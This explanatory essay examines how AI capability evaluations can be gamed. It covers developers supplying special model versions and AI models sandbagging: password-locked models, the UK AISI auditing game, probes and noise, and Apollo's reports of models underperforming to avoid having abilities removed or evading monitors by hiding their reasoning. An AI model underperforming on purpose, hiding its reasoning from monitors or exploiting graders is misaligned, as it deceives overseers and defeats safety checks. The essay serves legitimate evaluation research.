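Volkswagen's engineers faced a conflict between what the regulator permitted and what customers wanted, and an AI developer near a capability threshold could face the same conflict. The engineers satisfied both by making the cars behave one way in the regulator's test and another way for customers. They could do this because the test followed a published script. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the difference, because the cars would have passed every time.

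An AI developer usually runs its model on its own computers, so it could give testers one version and customers another, and the model would not need to recognise a test. Volkswagen, by contrast, had to put its cheating software in the cars it sold, where investigators could eventually find it. Even if a developer did train a neural network to behave differently under test, the network might contain no readable instruction to do so, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers.

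Real-world tests are also harder to arrange for AI than for cars. Anyone could buy a Jetta and measure its exhaust on the road, but there is no safe way to test whether a model helps people build bioweapons by letting them try. Outsiders can test a released model instead, but they have to get past its safeguards first.

The legal position also differs from that of car emissions. US law prohibits defeat devices, meaning equipment that bypasses required emission controls, and a car's nitrogen oxide emissions can be measured against a set limit. Dangerous capability has no agreed unit, so a developer that gave testers a poor harness could say it had made a reasonable choice, and perhaps nobody could show otherwise.

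Cheating would be harder for AI developers than for carmakers in one respect. Drivers cannot see or smell how much nitrogen oxide their car emits, but AI users quickly notice if a model that tested as weak writes excellent code. This protects readers of test results against a developer that understates its model's general ability, but much less against one that hides a single dangerous skill.

### Gaming in the other direction

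There seems to be no publicly documented case of a developer deliberately lowering a dangerous-capability score. This is only mildly reassuring, because such cheating can go unnoticed. Volkswagen sold its cars for about five years before the university study, even though the cars had to pass an official test. Few outsiders have been able to compare the AI model they tested with the one the developer released.

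The documented cases involve developers that wanted higher scores. In April 2025, Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 models and reported a high ranking for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena. This website, also called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes on pairs of anonymous answers. Meta had entered a different version of Maverick from the one it released. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Meta described the entered version in its own materials as an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation.

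LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also promised to add the public version to its ranking and change its policies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The public version ranked below several older models.

In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta's entry had "Experimental" in its name. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

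*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the same website, LMArena, let developers test several private versions of a model at once without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over the period studied. Meta's total rises to 43 with the inclusion of a separate ranking for models that handle images.

A developer that tests many versions privately can benefit from luck by choosing which result to publish. If 27 versions are equally good and their measured scores vary only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. A developer that wanted a low score could publish the worst result. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 20% of the time, and the developer gives each of 27 equally capable versions ten attempts. There is a 95% chance that at least one version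 fails all ten. The developer could then truthfully report that this version never succeeded in ten attempts.

The trick fails if outside testers run the chosen version again, because its real success rate is still 20%. It also fails if the developer has to announce every test beforehand, since readers would then ask about the other 26.

The LMArena cases show that a developer can easily supply a special version of its system for a test, and that at least one large developer has done so. They are weaker evidence that a developer would do the same to hide a danger. Misleading a safety evaluator would be a more serious deception than misleading a leaderboard, which is partly a marketing contest. The developer would also have less publicity to gain and would risk more if the deception were discovered.

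### A model of strategic developers

Evaluators can make gaming less attractive by keeping their tasks secret. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, analyses this mathematically as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate a score. The developer then decides what kind of model to build. Finally, the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants the highest possible score, while the evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society. Each knows only some of these tasks. The developer may know of tasks the evaluator has never thought of, but does not know exactly which tasks the evaluator has.

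If the evaluator announces a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best outcome for society when the evaluator is unaware of some relevant tasks. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a set it keeps secret, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

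**4B × TV**

B is the largest difference in score between any two models on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's expectations about the test differ from the real importance of the tasks. It is 0 if they match, which makes the loss zero, and 1 if they have nothing in common. The guarantee weakens quickly as they diverge. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula adds nothing once TV reaches 0.25.

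A score based on a single task is very noisy, so evaluators want to use more tasks. But every task they reveal helps the developer predict the next test. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on a public benchmark. When the evaluator never corrected gaps in its coverage, society's loss kept growing, and it grew faster if the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps, the loss peaked and then fell. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and rarely correct the gaps. Truong and colleagues describe this policy as the default for many benchmarks.

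The developers in this model always want high scores, so none of its theorems directly covers sandbagging, but part of the reasoning probably carries over. A developer that knows the 50 tasks in a hacking test can train its system to fail those 50. If it knows only that the test will involve hacking, it has to weaken the system's hacking ability in general, including skills that customers pay for.

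### Making sandbagging harder

Secret tasks are a good defence against a developer that trains its model to fail a known test. But they are hard to keep secret, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record every prompt the testers send. Evaluators need either new tasks for each test or an enforceable promise that the developer will not keep or use the prompts. They also need tasks that do not look like a test. Volkswagen's software, which detected when a car was being tested for emissions, would have been much less useful if regulators had measured ordinary driving.

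A developer can also give outsiders a way to check that the released model is the one they tested. One method uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's file. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. Testers record the fingerprint during the test, and an inspector later compares it with that of the model customers are using. Anyone can make this comparison if the model's weights are open, but for a closed model the inspector needs access to the developer's servers.

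Fingerprints don't reliably track changes in what a model can do. A developer may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint but not necessarily the model's capabilities. A new harness or a larger token budget can greatly increase what the model can do without changing the fingerprint. Inspectors would need to record the whole configuration and repeat some of the tests when it changes.

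Comparing the tested system with the released one would have immediately exposed Meta's special version of Maverick, but not Volkswagen's cheating, because Volkswagen sold the same cars that passed the test. Detecting a product that behaves differently under test requires measuring it in ordinary use.

Retesting after release is the closest equivalent to the road test. Evaluators can open ordinary accounts without telling the developer and run the same tasks again. If the tested model solved 2 of 50 tasks and the public one solves 15, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, though it could reflect improvements the developer made after the test. Retesting works well for programming tasks and harmless proxies for hacking. For tasks that the safeguards block, evaluators would need a version with the filters off, and the developer would again know who was running the test.

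Employees could reveal what outsiders cannot measure, but the Volkswagen case suggests that readers should not count on it. Engineers disagreed about the project at an early meeting, and in 2012 some of them explained the software to two senior colleagues, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. If 30 people knew such a secret and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in any year, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting eight years. Volkswagen's lasted about that long before outside engineers found the discrepancy. People who work together on a secret evidently do not decide independently whether to report it, perhaps because they share managers and a fear of losing their jobs.

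Legal protection for whistleblowers could reduce that fear, especially if it covers staff who speak to outside testers. A useful law would protect an employee who reports that the company has a much better harness than the one it gave the testers, even if the employee cannot prove an intent to mislead.

Penalties for false statements have to be large when detection is unlikely. If hiding a capability saves a developer $1 billion and the developer has a 10% chance of being caught, a penalty below $10 billion leaves it better off on average. Prison sentences may deter managers more than fines do, because shareholders pay most of a fine. But the threat of punishment works only if people believe that someone will check. Volkswagen eventually paid far more than most companies could afford, but the risk of such penalties did not stop its engineers from refining its emissions-cheating software in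 2014.

A penalty also requires the developer to have made a precise statement that could turn out to be false. OpenAI's assurance to METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities is a start, but a developer could dispute what "artificially" means. It would be harder to evade more specific statements, such as which checkpoint the developer supplied, whether it had trained the model on any of the test's tasks, and what its own best score was and which harness it used to get it. The law would also have to cover statements made to private evaluators, because misleading a nonprofit in a voluntary test may not carry the penalties that Volkswagen faced for lying to the government.

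An honest developer could sign all of these statements and still be wrong about its model if the model had learned to underperform without anyone at the company intending it.

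## Detecting abilities that a system does not show

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by UK AISI, describes two ways a developer could accidentally teach a model to underperform. The developer might try to delete dangerous knowledge but only teach the model to withhold it, or might train the model to stop refusing openly and find that it underperforms without saying so. A model might also fail on purpose because it expects a high score to have consequences.

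Researchers can measure how well testers uncover such hidden abilities by hiding one themselves. They train a model that does a task well to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Then they give the model, but not the password, to testers who try to recover the ability. If the model solves 10% of problems without the password and 60% with it, and the testers get it to solve 50%, they have recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80%. By repeating this with many models, including some that hide nothing, the researchers learn the testers' detection probability and false alarm rate. This is a version of Kaur's positive control in which the reference model hides its ability.

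Models can underperform selectively. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while still doing well on harmless ones. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with the search for language in apes, reports that the model was told to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and that it readily gave the correct answer under other instructions. Van der Weij's team also trained models to hide specific knowledge until they saw a password. These results show that a model that knows a dangerous subject can still score poorly on questions about it and normally on everything else. They do not show that a model would choose to fail, since these models were following instructions or training.

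### How few correct answers it takes

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers has been the most successful way to recover a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in open models with about 7 billion parameters, which imitated much weaker models unless given a password. The tasks included writing code, explaining errors in code, solving maths problems, and answering multiple-choice questions.

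On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct example, repeated many times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. This may be because a worked solution contains much more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model and were often wrong, the score rose but usually stayed well below what the model achieved with the password, however many examples the researchers added. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a test in which Anthropic looked for biological and hacking abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

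Testers who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them. If so, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. In one version, the researchers collected 640 attempts per round, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in criticising code. It did much worse in maths, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were hardly ever any correct solutions to strengthen. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the 32,000 attempts made over 50 rounds have only a 27% chance of including even one success.

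The abilities in this study were fairly easy to recover. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Felix Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, tested a kind of hiding that is harder to undo. Better prompts still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning did. Dangerous-capability evaluations increasingly rely on long tasks such as coding and hacking, so a tester who can only use prompts is least able to recover hidden abilities on the tasks whose results matter most.

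### An audit that the testers lost

In both of those studies the researchers knew which models were hiding something. UK AISI, with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a harder test, in which one team prepared five models and another team had to work out which of them were sandbagging. Two were sandbagging and the other three were harmless. The first team had given two of the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to see whether the testers would mistake oddity for deceit.

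A team of three or four testers first had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal states. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. For each model, they estimated the probability that it was sandbagging. To win, they had to give both sandbaggers at least 90% and every harmless model no more than 50%.

| Model | What it was | Suspicion without training | Suspicion with training |
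|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the testers judged only one of the five models correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Their one correct verdict, on Oak, was partly luck, because they suspected it most on a general reasoning test where it was not sandbagging. In the second phase, they judged two models correctly. One of the two models they cleared was sandbagging, compared with two of the five overall, so their clearance gave no reassurance. Five models are too few to estimate a detection probability, and the testers probably overstated their confidence because the rules rewarded it, but they made a serious effort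 and knew what they were looking for.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar had learned to make the mistakes a weaker model makes. The testers found nothing suspicious in its answers, but they did suspect Yew, partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of a small, harmless model, padded to look larger, and the testers had expected more of it. An AI agent that helped with the reading also treated Baobab's score of 49.9% as a sign of careful calibration.

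Prompting also misled the testers. They tried sixteen extra system prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses, because they thought a sandbagging model might suddenly improve. Harmless models often improved as much as sandbagging ones or more, and Cedar gained less than Yew.

Training was the exception. After the testers trained Cedar on one correct answer to a task, its score on that task rose above the level it reached when given the password. The testers ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking tasks, which led to a false negative for Oak. The team found only after the game that the same method would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 36 percentage points.

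Training on other tasks did not reliably recover hidden hacking ability. Training on a single science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged broadly. Oak hid only its hacking ability, and training on general reasoning or ordinary coding did not improve its hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a common step in dangerous-capability evaluations, did not recover hidden ability in either one, so a test with refusals removed can still miss it.

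The testers did better in the earlier practice game, where they caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no harmless model. Those sandbaggers were trained on examples produced under an instruction to underperform, and one sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The methods that failed in the main game may therefore be good enough to detect crude sandbagging.

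### Noise, internal states and suspiciously bad scores

Other methods try to detect the hiding itself and don't need correct answers to train on. One is to add random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform before it damages the underlying ability. This sometimes happened in early experiments. The UK AISI researchers found that noise roughly doubled the score in models that had only been instructed to sandbag.

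The effect nearly vanished when they tried the method on Cedar and Oak after the game. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models sandbagged and by 4% on tasks where they didn't. Even the scores of a model that isn't sandbagging should rise somewhat, because the measure takes the best result from several noise levels. The method also needs many runs, which takes a lot of computation for long tasks.

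A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, for instance to tell whether the model is making a true or a false statement. It then scores each new answer for apparent deception. Probes were arguably the best method in the first phase of the game. Cedar's scores were high on many tasks, and higher than when the researchers entered the password. But probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and they gave no useful information about Oak. The testers saw Cedar's high scores but did not trust them enough to act on them.

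Later work has not removed these doubts. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to recover abilities by changing how parts of the model interact. It reports that probes perform better on some models than others and generalise poorly to new kinds of deception. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) unlocks abilities by transplanting internal states, which it acknowledges requires access to the model's weights. A tester with that much access can usually fine-tune the model, a method that already works. The newer methods would be most useful on tasks for which nobody can write a correct answer, but researchers have the least opportunity to check the methods on those tasks.

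A check that takes much less effort comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians have long had to identify patients who exaggerate memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing, and will get 17 or fewer only about 4% of the time. A person who scores 10 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform, and found that they tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that always picks option B scores about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, the same as one that guesses. So although a score far below chance is strong evidence of sandbagging, a score at chance does not rule it out.

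### Models that underperform of their own accord

Apollo Research tests whether models sandbag without being told to. Typically, the model has a goal and learns that a high score would interfere with it. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes an early version in which the model's goal was to advance mathematical research, and it learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

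Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises its results on released models and their late test versions. The table also includes a detail about GPT-5 from Apollo's longer account.

| Model | Date | What Apollo reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Sandbagged when it helped to further their goals |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Sandbagged to avoid having abilities removed |
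| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Sandbagged, with strong evaluation awareness |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Declined to give a formal assessment |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Low rates of sandbagging |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No sandbagging on Apollo's tasks |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | May 2026 | Highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen |

These situations are artificial, and the goals often came from the testers. Apollo found that goals in the system prompt significantly influenced GPT-5's deceptive behaviour. The results show that several models would underperform if given a reason, but they don't show how often ordinary training gives models such a reason.

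The GPT-5.5 result looks the most reassuring in the table. Apollo set up tests in which the model understood that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in two of the tests, with or without such a threat. In a third, which gave it an incentive to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. Of the OpenAI models Apollo had tested, it was the first that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

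Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In the third test, 52% of the samples with the threat contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), compared with 0% of the samples without the threat. The threat itself evidently led the model to recognise the test. In some samples, the model explicitly called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

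GPT-5.5 may have scored well because it has no inclination to sandbag, in which case recognizing the test made no difference. Or it may have answered correctly because it recognized the check for sandbagging, and might act differently when it believes that a high score would really have bad consequences for it. OpenAI treats the reasoning traces as a reason to interpret the score cautiously.

In the third test, 0.4% of answers were wrong. Even if all the errors fell among the 48% of samples without marked signs of awareness, the model still answered more than 99% of those correctly. So its honesty did not depend on saying that it recognised the test, though it could still have depended on recognising the test silently.

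A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of whether it believes it is being tested. OpenAI has described an experimental model whose reasoning about how it was being graded became so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

Results from later models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Forkast, a news site, reports that signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 16% of Apollo's samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives 22.1%, so the two GPT-5.5 figures probably come from different versions or sets of tests, and the size of the fall is uncertain. Forkast reports 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra when the model reasons at length.

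If a newer model shows fewer signs of recognising tests, that would be good news if it were worse at recognising them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI warns in its own system card of a more worrying interpretation, presumably that the model still recognises tests but has stopped saying so. Similarly, METR could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't settle this with ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

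That argument is reasonable here only because there is independent evidence that models can hide what they are doing. Without such evidence, it could make any result look alarming, because it counts both good and bad behaviour against a model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI stresses that Astra mostly did this under instruction, and that overall it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But testers who rule out sandbagging in a model like Astra because its reasoning looks innocent are relying on a check that Astra has evaded.

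### Where training on correct answers fails

Fine-tuning avoids much of this difficulty because testers don't need to know the model's reasoning. Training makes correct answers more likely, and a small adjustment may be enough if the model already has the ability, whereas a model that lacks it has to learn the subject. One worked answer to a chemistry question contains very little chemistry, so if training on it raises the score on hundreds of other questions, most of the ability must have been in the model already.

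Apollo Research (2026) points out that the EU Code of Practice requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging. The experiments suggest that these methods should include fine-tuning when a model is near a danger threshold, but outside testers can fine-tune a model only if the developer lets them. Testers who cannot do so are in the same position as the team that cleared Cedar.

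Even with access, testers need correct answers to the dangerous task itself, since Oak improved only when trained on the kind of task on which it was hiding its ability. Testers could write these answers for a hacking exercise or a virology exam, but not for a months-long research project or any task at which the model is better than every available expert. Greenblatt and colleagues single out this last case as one where fine-tuning may be unreliable. Training a reasoning model on another model's answers can also disrupt how it normally works.

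Training can also teach an ability instead of revealing it. In the auditing game, training on one example raised most models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves. Training also raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, although Baobab was not hiding any ability, and this was one reason the testers kept accusing it. Oak's gain from training on the hacking tasks was nearly three times the 13 points that the password revealed, so even if the testers had correctly accused Oak, they would have overestimated how much it was hiding.

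Testers who want to show that a model was sandbagging have to determine whether training revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do so. If they only want to know how dangerous the model could be, they can use the higher score after training without knowing what caused the increase, especially if attackers could fine-tune the model themselves. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that, for now, developers train potential sandbagging away without waiting for a method that detects it. This will make some harmless models look more dangerous than they are. And if developers never find out which models were sandbagging, they won't learn how common it is or what causes it.

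### Tasks whose results people can check

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a more general reason for optimism, the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. Roughly, if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, they can train it to do the task. The testers don't need to know how to do the task themselves. Training can reinforce even occasional successes, so a model would have to fail on every attempt to keep the ability hidden.

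Greenblatt and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments support the hypothesis for coding, but their maths result shows its main weakness. The locked model failed so consistently at maths that training had no successes to reinforce. A model could fail this way deliberately, which researchers call exploration hacking. Testers can respond by first training the model on a few imperfect worked answers, so that some attempts succeed, and then switching to reinforcement learning. In the 2024 study, this combination often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

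Another objection is that a model might perform well whenever it recognises training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. This would gain it little on a checkable task, because the testers would already have seen what it can do. The objection is much stronger against anyone who trains a model on checkable tasks and assumes it will then be honest on tasks that can't be checked. Oak shows how that assumption can fail.

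Checking can also go wrong, because training may reward a model for exploiting a flaw in the automatic grader. Compute is a further limit. UK AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated network attacks, and at that rate the 32,000 attempts in the example above would take 3.2 trillion tokens.

The hypothesis supports negative findings about hacking more strongly than those about biology, where testers can safely check only proxy tasks. A model could perform as well as it can on the proxy tasks and still perform below its ability on the real task.

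### Whether planted weaknesses resemble natural ones

All of these recovery rates come from models that researchers had trained to hide something. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a natural case, a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, and say that few others are known. Researchers therefore can't check whether a method that works on planted weaknesses also works on natural ones.

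Natural ones would probably be harder to uncover. A real model's underperformance might depend on its circumstances in complicated ways, rather than on a simple password. In most of the 2024 experiments, the researchers had also trained the models to do the task well before hiding the ability, which may have made it easier to recover. To test part of this worry, they built very small models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned to hide it later. It is mildly reassuring that they could be unlocked, but the task was an artificial number puzzle. A model that sandbagged to protect a goal might also adapt to the testers' methods, which Cedar and Oak could not do.

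In other respects, natural sandbagging could be easier to catch. Cedar and Oak did not need to reason about when or how to underperform, because training had already taught them. A model that sandbags without such training has to recognise the test, choose which questions to fail and make the failures believable. If it does this in writing, a monitor may notice, as Apollo's testers did with the model whose goal was to do mathematics. This advantage will shrink if models need less written reasoning to sandbag, or get better at controlling what they write.

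The sample is also very small. One correct example was enough to recover the full ability of both sandbaggers in the main game, but two successes in two attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that works only 22% of the time. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a single team did the testing. A tester who fine-tunes a new model on the dangerous task and sees no improvement has much better evidence than one who only tried prompts, but can't yet say how often fine-tuning would miss an ability the model is hiding.
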